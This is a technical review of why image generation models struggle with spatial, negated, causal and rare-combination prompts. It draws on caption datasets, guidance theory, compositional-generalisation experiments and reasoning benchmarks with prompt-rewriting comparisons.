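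The images were the same throughout, so they don't explain the missing words. Dataset builders could ask for causes and outcomes, and a captioning model makes this practical for millions of images, but getting correct answers is difficult. Chatterjee and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 write spatial captions for about 6 million images, and human checkers judged only about two thirds of the sampled sentences correct. Newer captioners still make similar errors. When annotators corrected Qwen3-VL's captions for 1,520 images in *GPIC* (2026), mistakes in counting and spatial relations were among the common errors.

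Causes may be harder still. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 42% on Weng and colleagues' causal-order test, below the 50% expected from guessing. The score may partly reflect the phrasing of the questions, but it does not support using this model to write causal captions.

### Experiments that changed the captions

Even if a model's training captions seldom mention positions, it may draw positions badly for another reason. A better way to test whether the captions are the cause is to train the model on the same images with different captions. Chatterjee and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and about 13,500 images, each with an ordinary caption and a spatial one. They varied how often training used the spatial caption and measured accuracy with the spatial score of T2I-CompBench, an automatic benchmark.

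| Share of spatial captions | Spatial score |
| --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.154 |
| 50% | 0.178 |
| 75% | 0.161 |
| 100% | 0.140 |

The original model scored 0.151. Raising the share of spatial captions from 25% to 50% helped, so captions affect what the model can draw. But training on spatial captions alone left it slightly worse than before, because it often failed to draw the objects named in the prompt. The differences are small, and the 50% mix scored 0.184 in the main experiment, so some of the variation is probably noise. Spatial descriptions of about two sentences also worked better than a single sentence taken from the same caption in every setup tested.

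The choice of images affected the score more than the mix of captions did. Training on 444 images with fewer than six objects each gave a score of 0.131, while training on 444 images with more than 18 objects each gave 0.213. The effect of the images is harder to isolate, because captions of crowded pictures also describe more relations. Still, the result suggests that good captions are of limited use when the pictures contain little to describe.

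Adding negation to the captions helped much less. Chatterjee and colleagues replaced some phrases such as "to the right of a dog" with "not to the left of a dog". The two don't mean quite the same thing, because someone who is not to the left of a dog could also be behind it. On prompts with only negated relations, the score rose from 0.066 to 0.069.

Park and colleagues had more success by retraining only CLIP's text encoder, which several image generators use to read prompts. They took COCO images, had a language model suggest objects that might plausibly be there, used a vision-language model to check that those objects were absent, and stated in the caption that they were absent. On a test of whether an object is present, accuracy for the smallest CLIP model rose from 71.0% to 80.2%. When the absent objects were chosen at random instead, accuracy reached only 73.8%. The gap was smaller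 for the other three models, between 1 and 4 points.

Existing image generators also followed negated prompts better when fitted with the retrained encoder, even though their image networks were not retrained. At least some failures on negation therefore come from how the model encodes the prompt, so training the image network on more captioned pictures may not be the most direct remedy.

The evidence on causal wording comes from models that match images with text. Weng and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP variant on 4,891 examples, each pairing an image with correct and reversed causal captions. Accuracy rose modestly, from 50.9% to 61.5% on similar test images and from 51.3% to 57.4% on a different dataset, while humans scored 98% or more. These results don't show whether a generator would learn to draw outcomes from such text. Testing that requires datasets built to add reasoning to image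 generation.

### What editing instructions ask for

Editing data have a different weakness, because language models write many of the instructions. Brooks and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on hand-written edits to real LAION captions, including "make it afternoon", "change the background to a city" and "Without the water." GPT-3's own instructions include "Add a giant red dragon", "in the style of a coloring book" and "make her look like a zombie". These instructions change the lighting, background or style, or add, remove or transform something. The usual editing benchmarks test similar changes, since Liu and colleagues list adding, deleting and replacing as typical operations.

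Some of these instructions leave details to be inferred. "Make it afternoon", for example, doesn't mention shadows or the colour of the sky. In this pipeline, GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion have to supply those details before the editor trains on the result. In principle, this turns an explicit caption of the edited scene into a training example for an implicit instruction.

The edited training image depends on how much of the outcome GPT-3 describes in the new caption. For the zombie edit, GPT-3 only added the word "Zombie" to the front of the old caption. If it handled "drop a marble into the pool" the same way, the new caption might mention a marble but not where it ends up. The marble's position would then depend on Stable Diffusion, and the editor would learn from whatever image it generated.

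Brooks and colleagues expected this pipeline to limit how far their editor could generalise. Generalisation depends on the range of the 700 hand-written instructions, on how well GPT-3 invents edits and rewrites captions, and on Prompt-to-Prompt, the method that keeps the two pictures alike. Prompt-to-Prompt reuses the first picture's attention weights for a random share of the steps, between 10% and 90%, which suits a change of material better than a change of layout. As expected, the editor struggled with counting and with instructions such as "swap their positions", and it couldn't change the viewpoint. Training on a smaller dataset mostly reduced its ability to make large changes, but it could still make subtle or stylistic ones.

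The same paper also contains evidence against a strict reading of the missing-data argument. When Brooks and colleagues asked the editor to add boats to a lake, it also drew ripples, and when they asked for a city skyline, it also drew the reflection, though the instructions mentioned neither effect. Most likely, Stable Diffusion had learned from photographs that boats and ripples go together, so the pictures it generated for the editor's training set showed both. A model can therefore learn a common physical effect from pictures even when the text leaves it out. It is less likely to learn a rare effect this way, and it can't learn one that no picture shows.

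Negation seems to be rare in editing data too, apart from plain removals such as "Without the water." *NeIn* (2024) notes that negation had been little studied and provides 366,957 examples built from COCO, most of them for training. The editing models it tested struggled with negative instructions. A version of InstructPix2Pix fine-tuned on another editing dataset helped generate the examples, so they may inherit some of its limits.

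### What developers of closed models disclose

All of these counts come from open datasets, while several of the strongest image models are closed. According to Google's report on *Imagen 3* (2024), for example, each training image has an original caption, from alt text or a human description, and synthetic captions that several Gemini models wrote under varied instructions. Google removed unsafe captions, personal information and AI-generated images. Outsiders can't tell from this description how many captions mention a cause. The varied instructions make guessing harder, because caption wording changed so much with the instructions in Kamath and colleagues' experiment.

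Findings about LAION may not hold for these private datasets. On Kamath and colleagues' test of whether a picture shows the moment before or after an event, the CLIP models trained on LAION scored between 52% and 59%, close to guessing, while GPT-4o scored 95%. Yet GPT-4o scored only 22% on negation, slightly below chance. Kamath and colleagues don't draw firm conclusions from such results because the training data are not public. If GPT-4o fails on a counterfactual prompt, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether its training captions described anything similar.

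## Why learning from common pairs favours familiar images

Liu and colleagues' first premise is that models can hardly perform better than their training set. This could mean any of three things. The novelty claim is that a model cannot draw a scene that none of its training pictures show. The rarity claim is that it draws rare scenes worse than common ones. The accuracy claim is that it cannot be right more often than its training examples are.

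Suppose a prompt asks for a glass marble floating on a swimming pool. If the novelty claim holds and no training picture shows this, every attempt fails. If only the rarity claim holds, some attempts succeed, and more would succeed if the training data had included more unusual pictures of marbles. The accuracy claim concerns mislabelled examples rather than missing ones. If a third of the pictures captioned "marble at the bottom of a pool" show something else, the model should get that prompt wrong at least a third of the time.

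### Common pictures win when the text is weak

Training pushes the network towards the distribution of pictures that go with a text, $p(x \mid c)$. Bayes' rule splits this into two parts:

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how common the picture is regardless of text, and $p(c \mid x)$ is how likely that picture is to have this caption. A rare picture can still be the most probable one if the caption fits it much better than it fits common pictures. Few photographs show a two-headed calf, but hardly any photograph of an ordinary calf has the caption "two-headed calf", so a picture with that caption probably shows a two-headed calf. A picture's rarity can therefore explain a failure only if the caption also does too little to distinguish it from common pictures.

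Text can give the image network little guidance because the caption is vague or because the encoder loses part of its meaning. If "the marble floats" and "the marble sinks" produce nearly the same vectors, the network can hardly distinguish them. It then minimizes its squared error by outputting the average over the pictures for both texts, and nearly all of those pictures show a marble on the bottom.

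CLIP, whose text encoder several generators use, does confuse such texts. In *A Visual Leap in CLIP Compositionality Reasoning through Generation of Counterfactual Sets* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), CLIP chose the right caption for a picture 59.9% of the time when the two options differed in how objects were related, and 62.9% when they differed in attributes. Guessing would give 50%. Fine-tuning CLIP on generated sets of pictures and captions that differ in a few elements raised these figures to 85.7% and 73.4%. The test also depends on CLIP's image encoder, so the text encoder may not cause every error. Newer generators may lose less of a prompt's meaning, since some, such as Qwen-Image-2.0, encode prompts with a full language model.

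Samplers strengthen the text with guidance. At each step the network runs once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, $\varnothing$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two outputs:

$$v_w = v(z_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[v(z_t, t, c) - v(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

Ideally, this favours the distribution

$$p_w(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^w$$

With $w = 1$ it is the ordinary conditional distribution, and a larger $w$ gives the text more weight.

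Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks for a marble floating on a pool. Of every 100 pictures that would fit the rest of the prompt, 1 shows the marble on the surface and 99 show it on the bottom, so the prior odds of a floating marble are 1 to 99. Let the likelihood ratio $r$ be the network's estimate of how many times likelier this text is for the floating marble than for the sunken one. The odds of a floating marble are then $r^w$ to 99.

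| Likelihood ratio $r$ | $w = 1$ | $w = 3$ | $w = 5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5% | 56% | 97% |
| 2 | 2% | 7% | 24% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Guidance can only amplify a difference that the encoder preserves. If the encoder preserves a fair amount of it, guidance can make an unlikely image slightly more likely than the alternatives.

In practice, sampling only approximates this formula. Both outputs are estimates, and guidance multiplies the errors in their difference by $w$. The sampler also combines them separately at each noise level, so the final samples don't exactly follow this distribution.

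The favoured distribution can also be written as $p(x)^{1-w}\,p(x \mid c)^w$, a geometric combination of two distributions the network has learned. In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) conjecture that in some settings no technique can efficiently sample from such a combination with a diffusion model, because the network's estimation errors become catastrophic when the target lies outside the distributions it trained on. If this applies to guidance, increasing $w$ may fail on a rare scene even when the encoder separates the texts well.

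Prompts for ordinary things with odd features show the pattern that the formula predicts. *RADIANCE* (2026) gives the example of a dolphin with thorns, where the usual look of a dolphin suppresses the thorns even when the model can draw dolphins and thorns separately. The paper calls this effect "prior dominance". *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to a bias that models acquire from conventional training data.

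Some of these failures can be fixed without retraining, which counts against the novelty claim. *ADAPT* (2026) describes an earlier method, R2F, in which GPT-4o writes a more common prompt related to the rare one, and the sampler uses both during generation. It also describes a method that selects promising starting noise using a few reference images. If changing the noise is enough to get the rare picture, the trained network could already draw it, and the difficulty was in sampling it.

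### How performance rises with frequency

The best-known evidence for the rarity claim is *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, in which Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested 10 versions of CLIP and 24 image generators. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets and counted how often each occurred in the models' training data. They counted an image-caption pair only if the concept appeared in the caption and a separate tagging model also found it in the image.

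Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training examples of a concept, so going from 100 examples to 1,000 improved it about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The next table gives the accuracy of two CLIP models at naming what a picture shows, grouped by how often the concept occurred in training.

| Training data | Never | 1–10 times | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
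| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC3M (3 million pairs) | 5.1% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 44.3% |
| LAION-400M | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% |

The 60.4% for concepts that supposedly never occurred in LAION-400M is weak evidence against the novelty claim. Udandarao and colleagues set a strict threshold for the tagging model to avoid false hits, so it missed some real occurrences. They left the zero counts out of their main graphs for this reason. The table also covers recognising concepts, which is easier than drawing them.

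For image generators, the study's main graph plots how attractive the pictures look. Human ratings and measures of agreement with the prompt showed similar trends. Udandarao and colleagues also ran a more direct test on three generators, including Stable Diffusion XL. Each generator drew 25 of the rarest concepts and 25 of the most common ones, and the researchers looked for the closest match to each picture in a gallery of real photographs. The closest photograph showed the right concept less often for rare concepts than for common ones, by 8 to 13 percentage points depending on the generator. Frequency may not explain all of that gap, because many of the rare concepts are bird species or aircraft models that closely resemble others.

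*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found the same tendency in four generators. It took its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an image down into a small number of active features, rather than from a list of nouns. The generators tended to reproduce concepts that were common in natural images at about the right strength, and they made larger errors on rare ones.

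Collecting more web data does little to balance how often different concepts appear. In the datasets that Udandarao and colleagues examined, more than two thirds of the concepts had almost negligible frequencies. The frequencies also correlated strongly between datasets, at 0.63 to 0.97, even though different teams had gathered and filtered the data in their own ways. Developers try to correct the imbalance. *LongCat-Next* describes web data as dominated by generic portraits and common objects, which use up much of a model's capacity, and its team rebalanced the data down to about 300 million pairs. For a related model, the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes training small add-on networks on a few samples of rare concepts and styles, then adding a small proportion of the images those networks produced to the main training data. It reports better results on rare categories.

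Udandarao and colleagues counted single concepts, but a reasoning-heavy prompt usually combines common concepts in an uncommon way. For example, marbles are common, and so are things floating on pools, but the two rarely appear together.

### Rare pairs of common things

Two later studies of CLIP looked at combinations and reached rather different results. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, used tests in which CLIP has to find the photograph that matches a caption. They picked out cases whose objects all occurred in the training data but never all together. CLIP did about as well on these as on familiar combinations. The geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies predicted its success:

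$$f_{\text{avg}} = \big(f_1 f_2 \cdots f_n\big)^{1/n}$$

If one object in a pair has a million examples and the other has only a hundred, their geometric mean is 10,000, so the rarer object lowers the pair's average.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that the pairing does matter. They measured how much more often two words share a caption than chance would predict:

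$$\text{PMI}(a, b) = \log \frac{p(a, b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The image generator FLUX.1-dev then made pictures for 200,000 pairs, including some that never share a caption in LAION-400M. CLIP's accuracy at naming the main object was 14 points lower for the 5% of pictures with the least expected pairs than for the 5% with the most expected. Bad drawings of the least expected pairs could have caused a gap on their own, but pasting a small picture of an unexpected object into real photographs also lowered accuracy, by up to 10 points.

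The two results are compatible. Wiedemer and colleagues took their combinations from real photographs, so none can have been very strange, and they counted an answer as correct if it was among CLIP's top ten. Qu and Xie deliberately included unlikely pairs and used a stricter measure.

Qu and Xie also mention in passing that FLUX produced realistic images even for the rare pairs, which is more relevant to drawing. They base this on looking at examples, and FLUX's training data are not public, so some of the pairs may have been in them. To know that a combination is new to a model, researchers have to build the training set themselves.

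### Training on some combinations and testing on the rest

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, did this with pictures of single shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, giving eight combinations. They trained a diffusion model on 5,000 pictures from four of these combinations: a large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in only one feature. The model received a code for the three features instead of a caption, so errors in a text encoder could not affect the result.

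Until about the 10th pass through the data, the model drew most things in red, the most common colour in training. With more training, it overrode this learned prior and drew all four missing combinations. It learned to draw those with two changed features at around the 20th pass. The ability to draw the small blue triangle, which has all three features changed, appeared suddenly at around the 40th.

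The sudden arrival of the blue triangle has a simple explanation, because a picture is right only if every feature is right. If each of the three features comes out correctly half the time, independently, 12.5% of pictures are correct. At 80% per feature it is 51%, and at 95% it is 86%. Okawa and colleagues model this with $n$ abilities that each have a chance $p$ of being learned at any step:

$$P(t) = \big(1 - (1-p)^t\big)^n$$

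The larger $n$ is, the longer the curve stays near zero and the more steeply it then rises. For large text-to-image models, even the product of the separate success rates may be too optimistic. Vatsa and colleagues report that prompts combining counts, positions and negation succeed less often than this product predicts. In their illustration, three abilities with success rates of 70% each have a combined success rate of about 20%, rather than the predicted 34%.

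Okawa and colleagues also found that a model can fail to separate features that always appear together in training. When one value of a feature appeared only in small triangles, the model later drew small triangles whenever the input code included that value, even if the code also specified a circle. Fine-tuning on a missing combination did not fix this, and in some cases it overwrote what the model had already learned. Photographs have much the same flaw. If every glass marble pictured in a pool lies on the bottom, the pictures give a model no way to distinguish being a marble from lying on the bottom. Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed a similar problem in Okawa and colleagues' informal tests. It could recolour lizards and goldfish, but when asked for pandas in unusual colours, it tended to change the background or the lighting instead.

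### Why a perfect fit would only copy

The novelty claim does hold for one kind of model, namely one that minimises its training error completely. For a flow model trained on a finite set of pictures $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(N)}$ without captions, the best possible estimate of the clean picture is a weighted average of the training pictures:

$$\hat{z}_0 = \sum_i W_i\, z^{(i)}, \qquad W_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z_t - (1-t)\,z^{(i)}\|^2}{2t^2}\right)$$

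The closer the noisy picture is to one training picture, the more weight that training picture gets, which pulls the noisy picture closer still. By the end, a single training picture has all the weight and the model has reproduced it.

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains why real models behave differently. A convolutional network computes each pixel's update from a small neighbourhood around it and applies the same rule at every location. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best estimate that a network with these two restrictions can make. Every patch is still drawn towards a patch from the training data, but different parts of the image can follow different training pictures, which produces a mosaic of patches that agree locally.

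Their smallest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. An unrestricted model could only produce those two. If each pixel depends on the 3-by-3 block around it, the only rule is that the pixel has the majority colour of that block, and the number of possible pictures grows exponentially with image size.

Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and real trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures one by one. This experiment held nothing out. On four sets of small images, the formula's median $r^2$ (1 is a perfect prediction) was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best network on each set. For a network with attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture affect each other, the median was 0.77, still well above the 0.48 of the pure copying formula.

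So a model's originality comes from its failure to fit the data perfectly, and the same failure causes certain errors. Late in the process, the networks used neighbourhoods less than about five pixels wide, so they could start a trouser leg in one part of a picture without any information about how many legs there already were. The images computed from the theory and those generated by the real networks both included trousers with three legs.

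These models had no text prompts, so the theory doesn't explain how an instruction leads to a new combination. It does suggest why an implausible scene can look convincing. Each patch of water around a marble can be correct whether or not the marble should be floating there.

### How many combinations are enough

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, studied scenes with several objects. They varied colour, count and position, with ten values for each, so any two of these features form 100 possible pairs. They removed between 10 and 80 of those pairs from the training set but kept its size the same, and each individual value still appeared in training.

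Accuracy on the missing pairs fell as more pairs were removed from the training data. Larger training sets, up to 100,000 pictures, helped but did not prevent the decline. New colour pairs were easiest and new spatial relations hardest. When half the pairs were missing, the model's mistakes with colours and counts were usually close to the right answer, such as one object too many, but its mistakes with positions followed no clear pattern. In a more realistic version of the experiment with ten kinds of object, the model often drew only one of two requested objects if they had never appeared together in training.

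Stable Diffusion 3 tends to draw a given number of objects more accurately when that number appears more often in LAION-2B captions. This correlation doesn't show that rarity causes the errors, because large groups of objects are also hard to draw. Jeong and colleagues tested the effect of rarity by training on evenly balanced data and on data as lopsided as LAION's, and found little difference. Accuracy on colours and positions stayed above 90% either way, while counting failed at 10,000 and 50,000 pictures and recovered at 100,000, largely regardless of the balance. Placing the objects on a simple grid in the training pictures helped counting far more than balancing the data did.

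Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results so far in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* They trained diffusion models on simple shapes and measured the results with fixed rules instead of a model judge. With the total number of training pictures held at about 15,000, success on colour-shape pairs missing from the training set depended on how many colours each shape had appeared with. When each shape appeared with two colours on average, the model drew about 40% of the missing pairs correctly. With four colours it drew between 59% and 100% correctly, and with six or more it drew all of them correctly. Adding pictures of pairs already in the training set brought no consistent gain.

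Other pairs of features needed more coverage of the grid. For new combinations of size and position, the model got the size right in 46% of cases at 25% coverage and in nearly all cases at 75%. It still did poorly on combinations of shape and count at 75% coverage, partly because it drew touching objects, which the scoring program counted as one.

Values outside the training range were a different matter:

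| Feature | Values in training | New values inside the range | Values outside the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Radius of 5 to 20 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position | Up to 18 pixels from the centre on each axis | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 100% | 68.0% |
| Count | 2 to 7 objects | (none) | 52.5% |

Circles came out right up to a radius of 24 pixels and wrong from 27 pixels upward. Training on 80,000 pictures instead of 10,000 did not extend the range, and guidance did not remove the limit on size. Results also varied widely between training runs, which the averages do not show. Of ten rotation runs, four were accurate at every angle outside the range, and three made errors of more than 30° near the angle farthest from it. Asking for a position outside the range could also spoil features that were inside it, such as size and shape.

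A model's design also affects how well it combines familiar features in new ways. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, tested whether models could generate more objects than any training picture contained. In the models that succeeded, each part of the picture depended only on nearby pixels and the relevant part of the request, and forcing a failing model to work this way made it succeed. According to *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), models that learn continuous values recombine features better than models that learn to choose from a list of categories. Plain autoregressive generators, which pick tokens from a codebook, may therefore be at a disadvantage. Adding a continuous target to such a model improved its results on combinations it had not trained on.

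Most counterfactual pictures are closer to new combinations than to values outside the training range. A marble on the surface of a pool combines a familiar object with a familiar place, so these experiments give some reason to expect models to succeed. But learning was easier in the experiments than in real training, because each picture had a label that stated every relevant feature exactly, which real captions seldom do.

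### Being right more often than the data

The accuracy claim is not true in general, partly because of guidance. Suppose that 70% of the pictures with a certain caption are right, and that right and wrong pictures are equally common in the dataset as a whole (these numbers are also invented). A model that fits the data exactly is right 70% of the time. Guidance with $w = 3$ changes the odds from 7 to 3 to 343 to 27, so the model is right 93% of the time. It does better than its average example because most of the examples are right. If 70% of the pictures were wrong, the same guidance would make the model right only 7% of the time.

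Whether a model can do better than its data therefore depends on the kind of error. Udandarao and colleagues found that in 14% of the pairs in LAION-Aesthetics, a dataset behind many open generators, the caption and picture shared none of the tracked concepts. These mismatches are probably scattered over many different wrong pictures, so they mostly cancel out. Captions with errors can still be useful in practice, as Chatterjee and colleagues' spatial captions were. A shared habit, such as leaving out causes or photographing only sunken marbles, doesn't cancel out, because all the examples are biased in the same direction.

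Training on rewards can also move a model beyond its typical training examples. The model makes several pictures for a prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The model is no longer limited by its training data, but it must sometimes produce a correct picture for the judge to reward. If 5% of its pictures are correct, a batch of 32 contains at least one correct picture 81% of the time. At 1%, this falls to 28%. The judge must also recognise the correct picture, but the judges that Roy and colleagues tested often favoured familiar scenes.

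Of the three claims, only the rarity claim holds in general, and it needs qualifying. Models render rare things less well, but they can still correctly render a combination absent from the training data if its parts are common, the data pair each part with enough different partners, and the text distinguishes the combination from the usual scene. The novelty claim is true only of models that copy their data and, less strictly, of values well outside the training range. The accuracy claim applies when the examples share an error or the model never produces the right picture. Liu and colleagues' premise is therefore too strong as a general rule.

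## Prompts that leave the outcome to be worked out

Models also get ordinary pictures wrong, such as a carnation, a rotten apple or people laughing in a meeting, when the prompt gives only a clue to what the picture should show. Rarity therefore can't explain every failure.

### From the clue to the picture

*WISE* (Niu, Ning et al., 2025) tests whether image models apply knowledge of the world. One of its cases is galvanised steel in the early stages of corrosion from moisture. To draw it correctly, a model has to infer what the corrosion looks like. Galvanised steel has a zinc coating, which turns white when it corrodes, whereas iron turns red. Early corrosion has damaged only the coating, so the image should show grey metal with some white patches. Models often draw red rust instead, probably because most pictures of corroded steel show it.

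Other prompts depend on a single fact. For "common plants for Mother's Day", the correct picture shows carnations, but models may draw generic flowers. An idiom prompt in T2I-ReasonBench, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, describes a man telling a joke "to break the ice" at a meeting. The correct picture shows people relaxing, with no ice.

Some apparent failures on these prompts may be reasonable readings of a vague request. In pilot tests, Sun and colleagues used the prompt "A rubber duck and a metal ball in a water tank". A model could draw a small tank with the ball lying on top of the duck and holding it under water, which breaks no law of physics. The newer prompt specifies a large tank of still water, separate positions and a stable equilibrium, but still leaves the model to work out which object floats. The older prompt about a beach ball and a marble is vague in the same way as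 the pilot prompt.

### Scores on four benchmarks

WISE has 1,000 prompts about culture, time, space and natural science. T2I-ReasonBench covers idioms, text-heavy designs such as posters, people and places that the prompt doesn't name, and science. It had 800 prompts in Sun and colleagues' July 2026 conference paper and has 900 in the newest version. *R2I-Bench* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has 3,068 prompts in seven categories, from common sense to mathematics. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces T2I-CoReBench, which has 1,080 prompts and 13,536 yes-or-no questions. A third of its prompts test composition, with many elements stated explicitly, and the rest test reasoning.

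The table shows the best scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Version | Models tested | Best open model | Best closed model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WISE | 2026 | 27 | DeepGen 1.0: 73 | (none tested) |
| R2I-Bench | 2025 | 16 | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium: 45 | GPT-Image-1: 77 |
| T2I-ReasonBench | 2026 | 16 | Qwen-Image: 67.8 | Nano Banana: 90.3 |
| T2I-CoReBench, reasoning | 2025 | 28 | Qwen-Image: 49.3 | Nano Banana: 73.6 |

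Nearly all of these image models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table understates what current systems can do. For example, *Think-Then-Generate* (January 2026) reported a score of 79 on WISE for a model trained to reason before drawing.

The levels are not comparable between benchmarks, because the scoring rules differ. In WISE, a model judge gives each picture 0 to 2 points for consistency with the prompt ($C$), realism ($R$) and aesthetic quality ($A$), and the score is

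$$\frac{0.7\,C + 0.2\,R + 0.1\,A}{2}$$

A perfect-looking picture of the wrong thing can therefore score 0.30. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.32 overall, so it probably got few of the prompts right. Scores also depend on the judge. When Niu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a newer Gemini model, Qwen-Image's score dropped from 0.62 to 0.50, although the ranking of the models hardly changed.

In R2I-Bench, the open models did worst on mathematics, scoring between 0.07 and 0.19 out of 1, while GPT-Image-1 scored 0.58. When asked to visualise the twin prime pairs below 50, the open model Emu3 drew robots. Chen, Lin and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of mathematical pictures in the training data, but they did not examine those data. Mathematics makes up 26% of the prompts, so it lowers the overall averages considerably. Some of the other prompts, such as the attribute-style "Nineteen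 brown dogs and seventeen grey dogs", are hard to draw but leave little to infer.

In T2I-CoReBench, most models score lower on reasoning than on composition. Qwen-Image scored 78.0 on composition and 49.3 on reasoning. Imagen 4 Ultra, which had the highest overall score, got 82.4 and 72.9. A few weak models score higher on reasoning, partly because composition includes rendering text. BLIP3o-8B scored 30.3 on composition and 31.8 on reasoning, but it scored only 0.5 on the text prompts, and without them its composition score rises to 40.2.

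Sun and colleagues identify two bottlenecks. Many models don't infer what the prompt implies, and others describe it correctly in words but draw something else. Bagel's written descriptions of the science scenes scored 76.4 out of 90, while its pictures scored 56.0.

Comparing composition prompts with reasoning prompts can't show how much each bottleneck matters, because the two sets require different pictures, and those for the reasoning prompts may simply be harder to draw. A better comparison keeps the target state the same and changes only the prompt.

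### Telling the model the outcome

All four teams made this comparison by rewriting the prompts. An outside language model turns the implicit prompt into an explicit one, such as "grey metal with patches of white powder", and the same image model generates an image from it. If the score rises, the image model was able to draw parts of the scene that it had not worked out from the original prompt.

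T2I-CoReBench used OpenAI's o3 as the rewriter, and the other three used GPT-4o. WISE also gave GPT-4o the benchmark's explanation of the correct answer, so the model had little to work out. The table gives scores before and after rewriting, again out of 100.

| Image model | WISE (2026) | T2I-ReasonBench (2026) | T2I-CoReBench, reasoning (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 42 → 69 | 52.0 → 74.1 | – |
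| FLUX.1-dev | 50 → 73 | 57.1 → 76.9 | – |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 35 → 71 | 41.0 → 66.5 | – |
| Qwen-Image | 62 → 88 | 67.8 → 83.3 | 49.3 → 72.7 |
| GPT-Image | – | 87.8 → 89.9 | 69.0 → 79.9 |
| Nano Banana | – | 90.3 → 89.9 | 73.6 → 78.2 |

Rewriting the prompts brought Qwen-Image's reasoning score on T2I-CoReBench to within about five points of its composition score of 78.0. Most of the original gap therefore came from how the reasoning prompts were written, not from unusually difficult pictures.

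In R2I-Bench, rewriting the prompts raised Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's overall score from 0.45 to 0.58. On the 151 causal prompts, the category closest to interaction prompts, its score rose from 0.18 to 0.76. GPT-Image-1, a much stronger model, scored only 0.71 on the original versions of those prompts.

Sun and colleagues infer that the more a model improves, the more reasoning ability it lacked. That is only roughly true, because the gain also depends on how well the model draws. Let $i$ be the chance that the image model works out the target state, and let $d$ be the chance that it draws the target state correctly once it has it. If the rewriter is always right,

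$$\text{before} = i\,d, \qquad \text{after} = d, \qquad \text{gain} = (1-i)\,d$$

A model with $i = 0.9$ and $d = 0.9$ gains 9 points. A model with $i = 0.5$ and $d = 0.2$ gains 10, although it is much worse at inference. The ratio of the two scores, $i$, is a better measure of inference than their difference. (Real scores also include lucky guesses and points for stated details, so even the ratio is approximate.)

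T2I-ReasonBench includes both cases in which rewriting the prompt helps little. On the science questions that require inference, Nano Banana scored 87.4 with the original prompts and 87.1 with the rewritten ones, because it already inferred most of what was needed. The open model GoT rose only from 34.3 to 39.5, because it draws poorly even when the prompt describes the outcome.

The gains required no retraining, so the image models had already learned enough from their training pictures to draw many of the scenes they had been getting wrong. They lacked a connection between the clue and the scene. This fits the milder version of Liu and colleagues' argument, in which training text rarely connects causes with their visible results. The gains don't confirm that argument, because rewriting the prompt bypasses the missing connection without showing why it is missing. The image model may never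 have learned it, or the text encoder may be able to produce the answer but not pass it on. Qwen-Image's text encoder, for example, described the science scenes better (70.5 out of 90) than the full model drew them (59.3).

### What stays wrong after rewriting

Most scores were still well below 100 after rewriting. Niu and colleagues used the stricter Gemini judge to check whether rewriting WISE prompts with low average scores across models brought those averages above the cut-off. They found that 60.1% of these prompts stayed below the cut-off.

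| Category | Difficult prompts that remained difficult |
| --- | --- |
| Culture | 43.2% |
| Time | 62.4% |
| Space | 69.2% |
| Biology | 71.1% |
| Chemistry | 74.0% |
| Physics | 85.1% |

Rewriting the prompt helps most when the answer is the name of a familiar thing, such as "carnation", because the model then has little left to work out. Rewriting helps less when the answer is a particular state of a material, such as zinc in the early stages of corrosion, because the model still has to draw that state accurately.

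The 60.1% figure depends heavily on the cut-off. It matches the paper's results for a cut-off of 0.6, but the same results give 73% for 0.7 and 86% for 0.8. The figure is also based on averages over several models, some of them old, so a prompt can count as difficult even if Qwen-Image draws it correctly.

Image models can draw the wrong picture even when a rewritten prompt states the outcome. GPT-4o correctly rewrote one R2I-Bench prompt to say that a waterfall "cascades upwards from the base", but Stable Diffusion 3 Medium still drew the water falling. The same image model also drew the wrong number of dogs from a more detailed version of a prompt about brown and grey dogs. In T2I-CoReBench, a model failed to draw square car wheels even though the rewritten prompt explicitly asked for them. Upward waterfalls and square wheels are unusual, so the learned prior favors the ordinary versions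 even when the prompt is explicit.

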